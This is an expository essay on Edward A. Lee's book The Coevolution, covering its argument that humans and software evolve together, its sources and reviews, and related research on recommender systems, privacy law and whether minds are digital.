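# Edward A. Lee's "The Coevolution": humans and machines as entwined evolving systems

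## The book, its author and its fourteen chapters

*The Coevolution: The Entwined Futures of Humans and Machines* is a 2020 book by Edward Ashford Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Lee takes up the old joke that a chicken is an egg's way of making another egg, and asks whether a human is a computer's way of making another computer. He answers that people and digital technology evolve together, each influencing which versions of the other survive, so neither is simply the other's maker. He thinks continued symbiosis is more likely than machines wiping people out.

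### Lee's route to the thesis

Lee was born in Puerto Rico in 1957, studied at Yale and MIT, worked at Bell Labs and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. He began writing embedded software, which runs inside other equipment, in the 1970s. His research field is cyber-physical systems, which join computing to physical processes. Engineers know him best as an advocate of deterministic models, in which the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. A book about how little control anyone has over technology is a little surprising from someone with this career.

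Lee explains his change of mind in a May 2020 essay for the website Rorotoko. For most of his life, he considered the programs he wrote to be his personal creations. He later decided that his few lines only slightly altered an enormous body of existing tools and code, and he called his earlier belief "digital creationism".

The shift happened gradually. Lee's first book for general readers, *Plato and the Nerd* (2017), defends engineering as deeply creative work, but its ninth chapter already describes humans and technology as coevolving. He developed that chapter in *top down intelligent design*, an essay on the book's website that disputes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of software as a standard case of deliberate design. By May 2018 he was giving a talk called *Symbiosis or Annihilation*, which is roughly the choice *The Coevolution* presents to its readers.

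Lee also helped start digital humanism, a movement that wants computer scientists to work out the direction of technology with humanists and social scientists. Hannes Werthner, then dean of informatics at the Technical University of Vienna (TU Wien), coined the name. The movement held its first workshop in Vienna in April 2019 and adopted a manifesto there, which Lee was among the first to sign. He is one of the four editors of *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022), a collection from the TU Wien initiative, and was the first visiting fellow of a related programme in Vienna.

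The book does not fit the movement perfectly. In their foreword to the German edition, *Co-Evolution* (2023), Werthner and Ludger Hagedorn trace the movement to the demand that people shape technology to human values instead of letting technology shape people. Lee thinks technology shapes people in any case. In *Are We Losing Control?*, his essay in the 2022 collection, he concludes that people never had control and can at best nudge the process.

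### Evolution, symbiosis and the singularity

Darwinian evolution requires that the members of a population differ from one another (variation), that their offspring tend to share those differences (heredity), and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (selection). When all three conditions hold, traits that help individuals reproduce become more common with each generation, without anyone having to plan it.

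None of these conditions requires flesh or DNA. The economist Alfred Marshall made this point as a young man in Cambridge around 1867, in a talk recounted by Taylor and Dorin (2018) in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. He imagined a learning machine, built of wheels and bands, that could make others like itself with slight accidental differences. The machines best at supplying themselves with fuel would run longest, so natural selection would act on them by purely mechanical means.

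Coevolution occurs when two populations each shape the selection pressures on the other. A plant that becomes more poisonous favours insects that tolerate the poison, and those insects in turn favour plants with a stronger poison. Yoder (2025) distinguishes the strict sense, in which two particular species adapt to each other at the same time, from "diffuse" coevolution among whole communities of species. Lee's usage is closer to the diffuse sense, since the partners he describes are human culture at large and a vast assortment of programs. The human side also changes mainly through learning and custom, and Lee says outright in his essay on Dennett that he does not mean genetic change over generations.

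Symbiosis is a close association between different organisms, whether or not both benefit. It is mutual if both partners gain, as people and their gut bacteria do, and parasitic if one gains at the other's expense. It is obligate if neither can survive without the other. Partners can even merge. The biologist Lynn Margulis championed the theory that complex cells arose when one bacterium swallowed another and kept it as a working part instead of digesting it. Lee learned of this while researching the book, and admits that he had previously thought of evolution as little more than random errors in DNA.

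Lee opposes the story of the singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans are left behind. In this story, a machine becomes good enough at programming to write a better version of itself, that version does the same but faster, and eventually human engineers have nothing left to contribute. Lee associates the fear with James Barrat, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who wrote well-known books on it between 2013 and 2017. The story also has a hopeful version, in which people upload their minds to computers and live forever. Lee rejects the hopeful version because he doubts that a mind is something a computer can hold, and the fearful one because he doubts that machines would benefit from getting rid of the people they depend on.

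### Predecessors

The idea of evolving machines is almost as old as *The Origin of Species*. Taylor and Dorin trace it to Samuel Butler, an English writer who read Darwin soon after arriving in New Zealand in 1859. In an 1863 newspaper letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", Butler predicted that machines would succeed humanity as the dominant form. He expected them to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, for as long as they needed people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. In a second letter, from 1865, he described machines as extensions of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), people and machines evolve together under the pressure of the market, and he now feared that the machines were living off their makers as parasites. Within a decade, Butler had tried out most of the positions that Lee and his opponents still debate.

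Lee takes a general theory of copying from Richard Dawkins, who argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that genes are not the only replicators and coined "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation. Lee wants to add technology as a further class of replicator. He points out that, unlike a meme, a program running on a server can carry on by itself for a while. The publisher's description of the book also credits Dawkins with the line about the chicken and the egg, but Butler had used it a century earlier, in *Life and Habit* (1878).

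Lee says he first came across the thesis in George Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral*, in an interview from the first months of the pandemic, the FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*. Dyson had toured a Google data centre, and its thousands of servers struck him as something like a living thing that nurtured the people who looked after it. Dyson's earlier history of computing, *Darwin among the Machines*, takes its title from Butler's letter, so Lee's thesis is connected to Butler at least indirectly.

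The claim that technology is alive comes from Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, who in *What Technology Wants* calls technology as a whole the "technium" and treats it as a seventh kingdom of life. Lee found this too broad because Kelly includes inert objects, even a musical instrument. Lee sees life as a process, and thinks running software fits that description best among human products.

### The fourteen chapters

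Lee says in his Rorotoko essay that chapters 2 and 7 disagree with each other, and he recommends the pair to anyone who enjoys an argument. He did not write the book as a single line of reasoning. The fullest published guide to the other chapters is Ahlness (2021), *Edward Ashford Lee. The Coevolution*, a review in *Philosophy in Review* that covers every chapter.

The first two chapters, "Half a Brain" and "The Meaning of 'Life'", are about whether it helps to think of software as living. Lee introduces "living digital beings", his term for running, self-sustaining software such as Wikipedia, and looks for ways they resemble organisms. As Ahlness reads him, he cares more about whether the comparison helps us understand how the machines affect us than about whether they really are alive.

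Chapters 3 to 6 are about human and machine thinking. In "Are Computers Useless?", Lee considers whether technology makes people smarter or dumber and answers that it may narrow individuals while enlarging what humanity can think collectively. "Say What You Mean" starts with a person speaking without a script, whose words set off new thoughts that change what comes next. Lee traces creativity to this noisy feedback and leaves open whether machines have it. In "Negative Feedback", he treats being able to notice and correct one's own errors as a requirement for real intelligence. "Explaining the Inexplicable" is about machines that classify people and things. Humans are bad at explaining their own decisions, so Lee doubts that machines should aim to decide as humans do.

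Lee changes sides in chapter 7, "The Wrong Stuff". He draws on psychology to argue that thinking depends on having a body and living in surroundings, and that software will therefore never closely resemble us. In "Am I Digital?" he extends the argument to the belief that a human mind is itself a digital computation, which he calls "dataism" and regards as a faith. In "Intelligences" he sets aside the question of whether machines can match people. He thinks machines already have forms of intelligence unlike ours and have overtaken us in many respects. He advises readers who hope to upload their souls to skip chapters 8 and 9.

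"Accountability", "Causes" and "Interaction" form the philosophical core, and Lee concedes that the last two probably go too deep for a book of this kind. The practical question is whom to hold responsible when a machine makes a picture or does harm. One of Lee's cases is a portrait that three French artists generated with AI and sold at Christie's for about $430,000. They had used a teenager's software almost unchanged, and the teenager had relied on a technique invented by the researcher Ian Goodfellow. Lee argues that an agent must be able to reason about causes before anyone can hold it responsible, and that this reasoning requires a first-person self. He believes nobody could ever establish for certain whether a machine has such a self.

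"Pathologies" opens with a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. Lee responds to visions of conquest by machines by arguing that the harms of technology are better treated as illnesses than as invasions. The final chapter, "Coevolution", uses the earlier and partly conflicting arguments to make the case for coevolution, and suggests that people and technology may be approaching obligate symbiosis. Lee builds on the work of the biologist Kevin Laland, who divides human evolution into three stages. At first, humans adapted to the environment through genes alone. Then genes and culture influenced each other, as when dairy farming favoured adults who could digest milk. In the third stage, culture creates problems that only culture can solve quickly enough. Lee adds a fourth, "synthetic" age, in which human intelligence develops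 through interaction with machines whose workings people understand less and less.

### Publication and reviews

Lee's working title was *Living Digital Beings*, but his publisher thought it silly and likely to undermine a serious message. MIT Press released *The Coevolution* as an e-book on 25 March 2020 and in hardcover on 21 April, during the first pandemic lockdowns. According to TU Wien's *New book by Edward Ashford Lee* (2020), Lee pledged all his royalties to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, his favourite digital being. The full text has since become free to read through the publisher's open-access programme, Direct to Open, according to a library record for the book.

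The Viennese publisher Mandelbaum released the German edition, translated by Andreas Wirthensohn, in 2023. This 100-page booklet contains only chapters 13 and 14, so it presents Lee's conclusions but omits the chapters in which he argues against himself.

The book has had few reviews, three of them in academic outlets. Ahlness reviewed the original. The sociologist Tanja Kubes reviewed the German booklet for the website Soziopolis, and the education scholar Olaf Sanders reviewed it in a two-page notice, *Edward Ashford Lee* (Sanders, 2024), for the journal *Widerspruch*.

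Ahlness recommends the book to undergraduates, general readers and engineers. She finds it clear, light on jargon, and more accessible than *Plato and the Nerd* but no shallower. Her one reservation is that sceptics may accuse Lee of treating machines as if they were people. Most of her review is summary, so it is better evidence that outsiders can follow the book than that its arguments hold.

Kubes (2024), in *Homo ex machina*, also recommends the book as useful for thinking about how digital technology changes what it means to be human. She disagrees with Ahlness on two points. Ahlness takes the talk of living machines as metaphor, whereas Kubes insists that Lee means the biology literally. The booklet may partly explain this difference, since it omits the chapter that argues against the comparison. They also disagree about chapter 13, where Ahlness finds practical recommendations but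 Kubes finds no account of how anyone is to steer coevolution in practice. Lee's own summary for Rorotoko supports Kubes on this point, since it mentions incentives, penalties and better cooperation between disciplines, but no specific measure.

Her main complaint is that Lee leaves out earlier work on the subject. Social scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether people and things act together and change each other, and Kubes lists a dozen authors whom Lee never mentions, in either the booklet or the much longer original. They include Bruno Latour, who described objects as participants in social life, and Donna Haraway, who wrote about humans as already part machine. Kubes regrets the omission but is also pleased that an engineer who had not engaged with these authors reached much the same conclusions. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because one of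 the theories she sees confirmed is her own. The omission is also a problem for Lee, because critics of Latour have long objected that spreading responsibility over people and things makes it hard to hold the powerful to account. The same objection applies to Lee's book, which divides the blame for social media among its designers, its users and their culture.

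## How technology evolves with its users, and who controls it

### Digital creationism and the Internet

Lee defines digital creationism as the belief that every aspect of a technology results from an intentional human decision. The name likens engineers who think this way to people who believe a designer created living things. Lee's main opponent is Daniel Dennett, which is a little odd because Dennett argued for decades that minds, languages and cultures evolved without anyone planning them. But in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett contrasted evolution with software. An engineer who programs a lift controller has to foresee every situation that might arise and decide how the lift should respond. Dennett thought the Internet was also "intelligently designed and built" in this way for a practical purpose.

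Lee answered Dennett in a 2018 *Communications of the ACM* article, *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* He largely accepts Dennett's example of the lift, because engineers do specify the behaviour of safety-critical systems, although their methods for doing so have changed through trial and failure. The Internet, by contrast, was mostly not designed from the top down. ARPA, the American defence research agency, funded a few of the protocols that computers use to exchange data, and even those came after many failed experiments. It had little to do with web pages, search engines or YouTube, which came out of fierce competition among companies.

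This is a good answer to Dennett's remark about the Internet, but it is weaker against his general position. He could reply that somebody designed each protocol and each search engine, and that the Internet is the sum of them. Hardly anyone believes in digital creationism as Lee defines it, since a single bug shows that people did not intend *every* aspect of a program. The interesting question is how much of the outcome design explains, and Lee's answers vary. In the 2018 article, he calls software a mixture of design and evolution. In an April 2020 blog post, *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines*, he gives natural selection at least as big a role as design. Later, in *Are We Losing Control?*, he writes that programmers' tools affect the result more than all their deliberate decisions. He offers no way to measure these shares.

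### Boats, code and Facebook

Lee's favourite illustration comes from the French philosopher Alain (Émile-Auguste Chartier), who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copied each boat from an older one. A badly made boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it. In that sense, Alain wrote, "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Dennett quotes the same passage, and Lee complains that Dennett fails to notice how well it fits software.

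In software, programmers produce the variation. They almost never write a program from scratch. They take pieces from the code-sharing site GitHub, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and the libraries that come with a programming language, then write a few lines to join them. Lee calls these reusable pieces the codeome, by analogy with the genome.

In software, heredity comes from copying. When a piece of code works well, programmers put it into a library or a development tool, and later programs reuse it. Lee treats programs that can exchange parts in this way as a species. His example is JavaScript, whose programmers routinely build new modules from downloaded ones.

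Users do most of the selecting. They ignore most programs, but a program they like brings in money, which pays programmers to develop and spread it further. Lee says in his Rorotoko essay that the ability to "go viral" matters more in this selection than technical excellence.

Lee's main modern example is Facebook. In his FUTURES Podcast interview, he says that thousands of programs were doing much the same thing and most went extinct. He argues that the programs that spread best survive, and addictive programs spread very well, so no executive had to plan the addiction. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. He thinks a quite different design might have emerged if users had been happy to pay for social networking.

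Facebook fits the pattern less neatly than the boats do. People copy a good boat, whereas Facebook has grown as a single system. Its clearest descendants are parts, such as React, a library for building web interfaces that Facebook released in 2013 and that many unrelated sites now use. The company also does a lot of the selecting itself. Like other large web firms, it tests versions of a feature on samples of users and keeps the ones that score best. This is variation and selection, and quite possibly nobody intended the side effects of the winning version. But somebody at the company chose what to measure, and Facebook would have developed differently if they had chosen another measure.

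### The portrait of Edmond de Belamy

Lee distrusts any story that credits a single creator. His main example, also discussed in his chapter on accountability, is the AI-generated *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which sold for $432,500 in 2018. Three artists working under the name Obvious made it using software they found on GitHub by a teenager, Robbie Barrat. It also relied on Goodfellow's technique, the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. The artists acknowledged at least their debt to Goodfellow in the portrait's name, since "bel ami" is roughly French for "good fellow".

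Lee thinks the real artwork was the idea of being first to put an AI-generated painting up for sale at Christie's. In his slides for a 2022 summer school in Vienna, *Are We In Control?*, he places it near Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal that Duchamp submitted to an exhibition. He considers the artists' contribution a very small but clever change to what already existed, and allows that they perhaps deserved the money. He thinks people also give too much credit in software when they say that Mark Zuckerberg created Facebook.

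The portrait is a good argument against lone creators but a weaker one against design, because everyone involved acted on purpose. Goodfellow wanted a better way to generate images, Barrat wanted usable code, and the artists wanted a sale. The credit can also be divided despite the long list of contributors, and Lee does so himself in a couple of sentences.

### How tools change people

In Lee's account, technology changes its users, which makes the process coevolution, whereas Alain's sea stays the same whatever boats people build. Lee's slides describe users as the sea that technology navigates, but add that technology shapes this sea.

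Lee starts with programming. He thinks computers already teach humans to program, which people overlook when they ask when computers will learn to program themselves. Code editors flag errors and suggest insertions as someone types, and a search shows how others solved the same problem. Lee says these tools guide his thoughts as he works, and estimates that they have made him orders of magnitude more productive than he was ten years earlier. The code he writes with them may then become part of later tools.

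Lee calls even pencil and paper an intellectual prosthesis, meaning a tool that allows a kind of thinking the brain cannot manage alone. When a historian of science described Richard Feynman's handwritten notes on quantum electrodynamics as a record of his thinking, Feynman objected that the notes *were* his thinking, which had happened on the paper and in his brain together. Lee's other example is Sumerian clay tablets, which hold mostly bureaucratic records. People are bad at keeping numbers in their heads, so the tablets made possible a society that depended on reliable accounts.

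Lee goes further in the interview, saying that human brains are about 10% smaller than they were 10,000 years ago, perhaps because external aids took over some of their work. Later research leaves this in doubt. DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, dated a reduction to around 3,000 years ago and similarly suggested that shared knowledge had made large brains less necessary. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same skull data and found no reduction at all. Lee's argument doesn't depend on this claim, since he says elsewhere that he does not mean genetic change, and computers are far too recent to have affected brain size in this way.

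There is better evidence that machines change how people talk. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses. They compared each word's frequency with that of a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers in science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than this comparison predicted. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer certain synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". When the players later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its preferred word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

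The effect on real speech is less certain. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted English, found a moderate and selective shift towards the models' vocabulary but no significant rise in "delve". It also warns that nobody can observe how English would have changed without chatbots, and that chatbots may only amplify trends already under way. The two studies differ less than they seem to, because Yakura and colleagues found a rise of only 9% in a general sample of podcasts. In their data, "delve" later fell below the expected level, around the time the public learned to recognise it as a sign of machine-written text, while "showcase" and "meticulous" stayed up. So users pick up habits from the machine and can drop one once they notice it.

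### Is it really Darwinian?

Programmers change code deliberately, whereas genes mutate without regard to what an organism needs. Lee replies to this objection that biological variation is less haphazard than he used to think. Bacteria acquire genes by horizontal gene transfer, which Boto (2015) defines in *Horizontal Gene Transfer in Evolution* as the transmission of genetic material between organisms outside the line of descent. For example, a virus may carry DNA from one bacterium into another. Lee calls the programmer's version "horizontal code transfer". He also cites endosymbiosis, the merger that probably gave complex cells their internal parts, as an evolutionary change much larger than a copying error.

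Lee overstates his case when he says antibiotic resistance evolves much too quickly for random mutation to explain. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis becomes resistant almost entirely through mutations in its own genes. In *Spatiotemporal Microbial Evolution on Antibiotic Landscapes*, Baym and colleagues (2016) let *E. coli* spread across a giant dish containing bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic. Within about ten days, mutants were growing in a thousand times the dose that had stopped their ancestors, with no resistant neighbours to acquire genes from.

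Lee is right that horizontal gene transfer spreads much of the resistance that hospitals face. It is also a good parallel for a code library, because it shows that variation can arrive in large, ready-made pieces. But it does not answer the objection about foresight, since the genes a virus carries are not chosen for what its next host will need.

Lee gives a better reply in the 2018 article, where he asks whether "facilitated" evolution is still evolution and points to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal groups about 540 million years ago. On one theory, it began when eyes made hunting possible, and predators then sped up the evolution of other species by killing many of them off. Everyone would still call this evolution. Lee concludes that programmers are partly designers and partly breeders. These comparisons are imperfect because programmers write the variation themselves,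 with a goal in mind, while predators only select and breeders mostly wait for useful variation to appear.

Even so, selection can explain a lot if programmers are bad at predicting what will last. Suppose a thousand companies each carefully design a social network and one survives. Their intentions explain why the networks existed but not why that one survived. Lee's argument therefore depends on how well designers can foresee success. The death rate of software suggests that they often can't. Shape of Code's *Source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020) reports that most source code lasts only a few years, and Lee says the same of most of the code he has written. But a high death rate is not enough for natural selection, which requires deaths that depend on inherited differences. A lot of code disappears because a project ended or a company closed, whatever its quality.

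### Looking for the feedback loop

An economist could describe most of this without evolutionary theory. Companies copy what works, customers choose among them, and those that lose out go bankrupt. To prefer Lee's account, one would need an observation for which the two accounts predict different results.

Lee took Alain's example of the boats, by way of Dennett, from Rogers and Ehrlich's *Natural Selection and Cultural Rates of Change* (2008). The paper compared canoes from different Polynesian cultures and found that features affecting seaworthiness had changed more slowly than decoration. One would expect this if unseaworthy canoes were lost at sea, but builders who chose not to alter a working hull would produce the same pattern.

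A more promising way to distinguish coevolution from the simple market story is to look at what customers want. In coevolution, the product changes what people want and their new wants then change the product, whereas in the market story people already know what they want and companies adapt to it. Observing this would require following both the product and its users through several rounds of change.

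In *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, who cite Lee's book, describe what such a study would need. They focus on recommender systems, which suggest videos, products or routes. These systems are retrained on people's choices, and their new suggestions influence the next choices. Researchers would have to record what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the system changed when its owner retrained it on those reactions. Existing data usually cover only the choices. The platforms hold the rest, so most studies can show influence in one direction at best. Comparison is also difficult because, as *Social Physics* (2026) points out, these systems often intervene on a large scale without an untreated control group.

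Some of the same researchers have since simulated the missing rounds. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records and ran eight recommender systems for two simulated years, retraining them every month. They varied how often people followed a recommendation, from never to always. In the Amazon version, more reliance on recommendations generally concentrated demand on fewer products. Under one system, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0 means purchases are spread evenly and values near 1 mean a few products take nearly all of them.

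They also found that each person's consumption became less varied over time, which they attribute to the feedback loop. This result is harder to interpret because it held at every level of reliance on recommendations, apparently including zero, where recommendations can't be the cause. A more likely cause is the model of unaided choice, in which 80% of the options are already popular or have been chosen by the person before.

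This research offers ways to look for a feedback loop between people and machines, and its simulations show that such a loop could matter, but nobody has yet followed one on a live platform. Biologists, similarly, have not documented selection in both directions even for some textbook examples of coevolution, such as yuccas and the moths that pollinate them. Even a complete record of a loop on a platform would fall short of Lee's thesis, because a single recommender that a company keeps retraining is learning and has no offspring. Pedreschi and colleagues use "coevolution" to mean continuous mutual influence, which is much easier to establish than Darwinian evolution.

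### Nudging instead of controlling

Lee thinks how governments should regulate technology depends on whether people design it or coevolve with it. If bad outcomes come from bad decisions by engineers and executives, the law should constrain those people. If they come from a feedback loop between people and technology, the law can intervene anywhere in the loop, including in how people use the technology. Regulators can't expect to control the process, because each intervention changes what comes next, but they can nudge it with incentives and penalties.

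Lee returns most often to education as an intervention. He suggests that people would better understand the game *Pokémon GO* if they knew that businesses pay its maker to place creatures near their doors. He also mentions stronger laws on libel and hate speech. He expects little from banning particular technologies, and he warns that breaking up monopolies might make things worse by speeding up mutation. Teaching ethics to engineers would not be enough either, because a complex process can go wrong even if everyone in it behaves well. He also does not trust the common safeguard of a "human in the loop", where a person must approve what a machine decides, because machines that can influence how people vote and where they walk can also influence the person who approves a weapon strike.

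Lee's essays partly answer Kubes's complaint about steering, since education and libel law are identifiable measures. But Lee does not say what schools should teach, which uses deserve a penalty, or how to tell whether a nudge has worked. He could have filled these gaps after ChatGPT appeared, but the policy section of his 2024 chapter, also called *Are We In Control?*, repeats the earlier one almost word for word. It adds that people should learn to use language models intelligently instead of trying to suppress them. The chapter also argues that ChatGPT's abilities surprised even its makers and that this undermines belief in intelligent design. Surprise does show that nobody planned those abilities, but as with an unexpected bridge collapse, it does not show that they evolved.

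If coevolution is too unpredictable to control, it is unclear why the effects of nudges would be predictable. Lee says that gentle nudging can redirect a supertanker, but a supertanker has someone steering it along a known route. Others who accept the feedback loop between humans and machines favor something closer to ordinary regulation. Pedreschi and colleagues want political action to spread ownership of recommender systems more widely, because a few companies now decide how to retrain them. In a 2026 survey of 386 experts, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Resilience in the Age of AI*, respondents called for an "institutions-first" approach, which puts much less of the burden on users than Lee does.

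Lee's main evidence against regulating producers is that privacy laws have failed. He says they have produced only fine print and annoying pop-ups, perhaps because users will give up their privacy even when warned of the consequences. He cites no data for this. Studies of the GDPR, the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, only partly support his claim.

The law did change how companies behaved. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors in the week after it took effect. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, attribute the disappearance of about a third of the apps on Google's store to the law. Lawmakers had hardly planned that loss, which looks a lot like a sudden change in an ecosystem, so Lee could fairly cite it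 in support of his view.

Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that only about 12% of the consent pop-ups they examined on popular British websites met the law's minimum requirements. In a small experiment, they also found that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Many people who seem to give up their privacy are responding to a design that the law was supposed to prevent. Enforcement seems to matter too. Most of the fall in outside vendors had vanished by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

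## Whether software is alive and whether minds are digital

### Is Wikipedia alive?

Lee calls Wikipedia a living digital being, meaning the running process rather than the code on a disk or the machines that execute it. In the FUTURES Podcast interview, he goes through the usual signs of life and finds a version of each in Wikipedia, though some match much better than others.

Persistence is the best of Lee's parallels between Wikipedia and a living thing. Wikipedia has run continuously since 2001 although none of its original servers remain, and Lee compares this to a body that keeps going while it replaces its cells. Wikipedia also responds to stimuli, in the form of requests and edits that arrive over the internet, but so does a thermostat. Lee also cites its growth from one server to hundreds, but people buy and install those servers, whereas a tree builds itself out of what it absorbs.

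Reproduction and inheritance are harder to attribute to Wikipedia. Lee counts the thousands or perhaps millions of other wikis as its offspring, which inherit its traits as pieces of codeome. Many of them run MediaWiki, the software that Wikipedia's developers wrote. But somebody has to install each copy, which comes without Wikipedia's articles, editors or rules. It seems more accurate to say that MediaWiki has offspring, but MediaWiki on a disk is the kind of static object that Lee doesn't consider alive. He admits that software reproduces "mostly with our help, for now". Needing help doesn't disqualify software, since many plants can't reproduce without insects, but insects don't assemble the seeds the way people set up each new wiki.

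The last sign of life is homeostasis, the ability to keep internal conditions stable. Lee's example is the computer-controlled air conditioning in the server centres, but by that standard most modern offices would also count as partly alive. The bots that undo vandalism on Wikipedia, often within seconds, would be a better example because they stabilise the encyclopedia itself rather than the building around it.

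The list leaves out what the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela considered the defining feature of life, which is that an organism continually makes its own components. Wikipedia makes none of its hardware, and volunteers write nearly all of its text. The comparison might hold if the volunteers count as part of the organism, but then the software is only part of the living thing.

### A metaphor, up to a point

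Lee describes software as a living digital being, but he calls this a metaphor and warns against pushing it too far. He wants readers to stop thinking of software as a tool they fully control. He compares it to bacteria in the human gut, which he says make proteins that cause people to crave the foods the bacteria thrive on. The evidence for this comes mostly from animals. Neither the bacteria nor Twitter intends anything, but Lee thinks both can change what people want.

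Ahlness also reads it as a metaphor, but Kubes does not. She notes that programs in Lee's book age, die and get killed, and that in *Plato and the Nerd* he describes programmers as helping software beings have sex. Lee's essay on the Plato and the Nerd website gives her reading some support, since it uses the phrases "technospecies" and "classic survival of the fittest" with no sign that he means them figuratively.

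Lee offers "software is alive" as a useful comparison but means "software evolves by natural selection" literally, and separating these claims mostly resolves the disagreement. The two positions are consistent because evolution requires only variation, heredity and selection. Marshall's imaginary machines of 1867 would have evolved without being alive. The poor matches in the Wikipedia comparison therefore barely weaken the coevolution thesis. The word "living" can still mislead, because it makes a program sound more independent of its owners than it is.

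Lee also separates life from consciousness and rights. Garden plants, for example, are alive, but nobody holds them responsible for anything. He thinks consciousness comes in degrees and starts from simple mechanisms. Worms with a couple of hundred neurons can distinguish motion they caused from other motion, and Lee says much existing software can too. He expects societies to decide about machine rights through culture and law, as they have with animals, and thinks they may never want to grant any.

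### The case against dataism

In chapters 7 and 8, Lee turns to the differences between people and computers. His target is dataism, the belief that a human mind is a digital computation. The publisher's summary, on Porchlight Books' *Coevolution* (2020) page, describes this belief as "scientifically indefensible". Lee's argument in the interview is more careful:

1. A computation, as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church defined it, proceeds in discrete steps, operates on digital data and eventually stops.
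2. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. It cannot imitate every possible machine, although people often describe it that way.
3. So even if the brain is a machine, which Lee is willing to assume, it does not follow that a computer can reproduce it.
4. Nobody has shown that the brain is a machine of Turing's kind, so dataism is a faith.

Lee is right about the universal Turing machine. The weather, for example, changes continuously rather than in steps, so a computer can only approximate it.

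Dataists would object to the fourth premise. They point out that a neuron either fires or doesn't. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as logic gates, and in the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that other materials could realise the same mental functions. Lee replies that this ignores when neurons fire, which neuroscientists know to be important. But a computer can represent timing too. To rule out a simulation, Lee would need to show that timing matters to unlimited precision, which nobody has done.

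In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, Lee (2022) adds an argument from chaos. When a chaotic system is simulated, tiny errors grow until the simulation no longer matches the original, which is why forecasters can't predict the weather far ahead. If brains are chaotic, a simulated brain would eventually diverge from the real one. However, a simulated person who made different choices from the original might still have a mind, just as a simulated storm that takes a different path is still realistic.

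The paper's definition of computation also requires all the input to be available at the start and the output to come at the end, with no interaction in between. In an example Lee borrows from the computer scientist Peter Wegner, a cruise control measures a car's speed, opens the throttle if the car is too slow and closes it if the car is too fast. To do the same job without interaction, a program would have to calculate every throttle setting before the trip, which is 72,000 settings for two hours of driving at ten a second. Its input would have to include every hill on the route and the weight of every passenger.

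This shows how narrow Turing's definition is, but it reveals little about the limits of computers. The cruise control in a modern car runs on a digital chip, and Lee acknowledges that digital computers routinely do things that fall outside the definition. If minds are interactive, they are not computations in Turing's sense, but the same is true of web browsers, which run on digital computers.

### Shannon's limit and mind uploading

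Lee also uses a theorem that Claude Shannon published in 1948, which limits how much information a noisy channel can carry. For the standard kind of random noise, the limit in bits per second is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A channel with a bandwidth of 3,000 Hz, roughly that of an old telephone line, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 can carry 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits a second. An hour of this comes to about 13 megabytes. A better instrument raises the figure, but it stays finite as long as there is any noise.

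Every measurement of a brain is a noisy channel of this sort. In *Are Real Numbers Real?* (2017), a post on the website for his earlier book *Plato and the Nerd*, Lee concludes that no experiment could refute the claim that a finite number of bits can encode a mind. The claim is therefore not scientific by Karl Popper's standard, which requires scientific claims to be open to refutation.

No measurement could show the opposite either, that a mind requires infinitely many bits, because the measurement itself would yield only finitely many. This is enough to cast doubt on dataism, which is Lee's stated aim in the interview, but not to make it indefensible. Scientists also accept some claims because a well-tested theory implies them. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin cites the Bekenstein bound, a result in theoretical physics that he takes to mean that any physical system contains a finite number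 of bits. Lee replies that this confuses two kinds of entropy, only one of which counts bits. Many physicists read the bound as a limit on the number of distinguishable states, and if they are right, the claim that minds are finite has at least indirect support.

Lee suggests in the same post that infinite minds would explain why children don't inherit their parents' knowledge, since DNA can carry only finitely many bits. A simpler explanation is that nothing writes memories into eggs and sperm. Digital information also has to be copied to be passed on, which is why a new phone doesn't come with the photos stored on an older one.

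All this bears on mind uploading. The roboticist Hans Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it. "The rest is mere jelly", he wrote in 1988, as quoted in Shores's *Misbehaving Machines*. Lee doubts that a digital machine could hold the pattern. He adds that if a company sold uploads, nobody except perhaps the customer could know whether one had worked.

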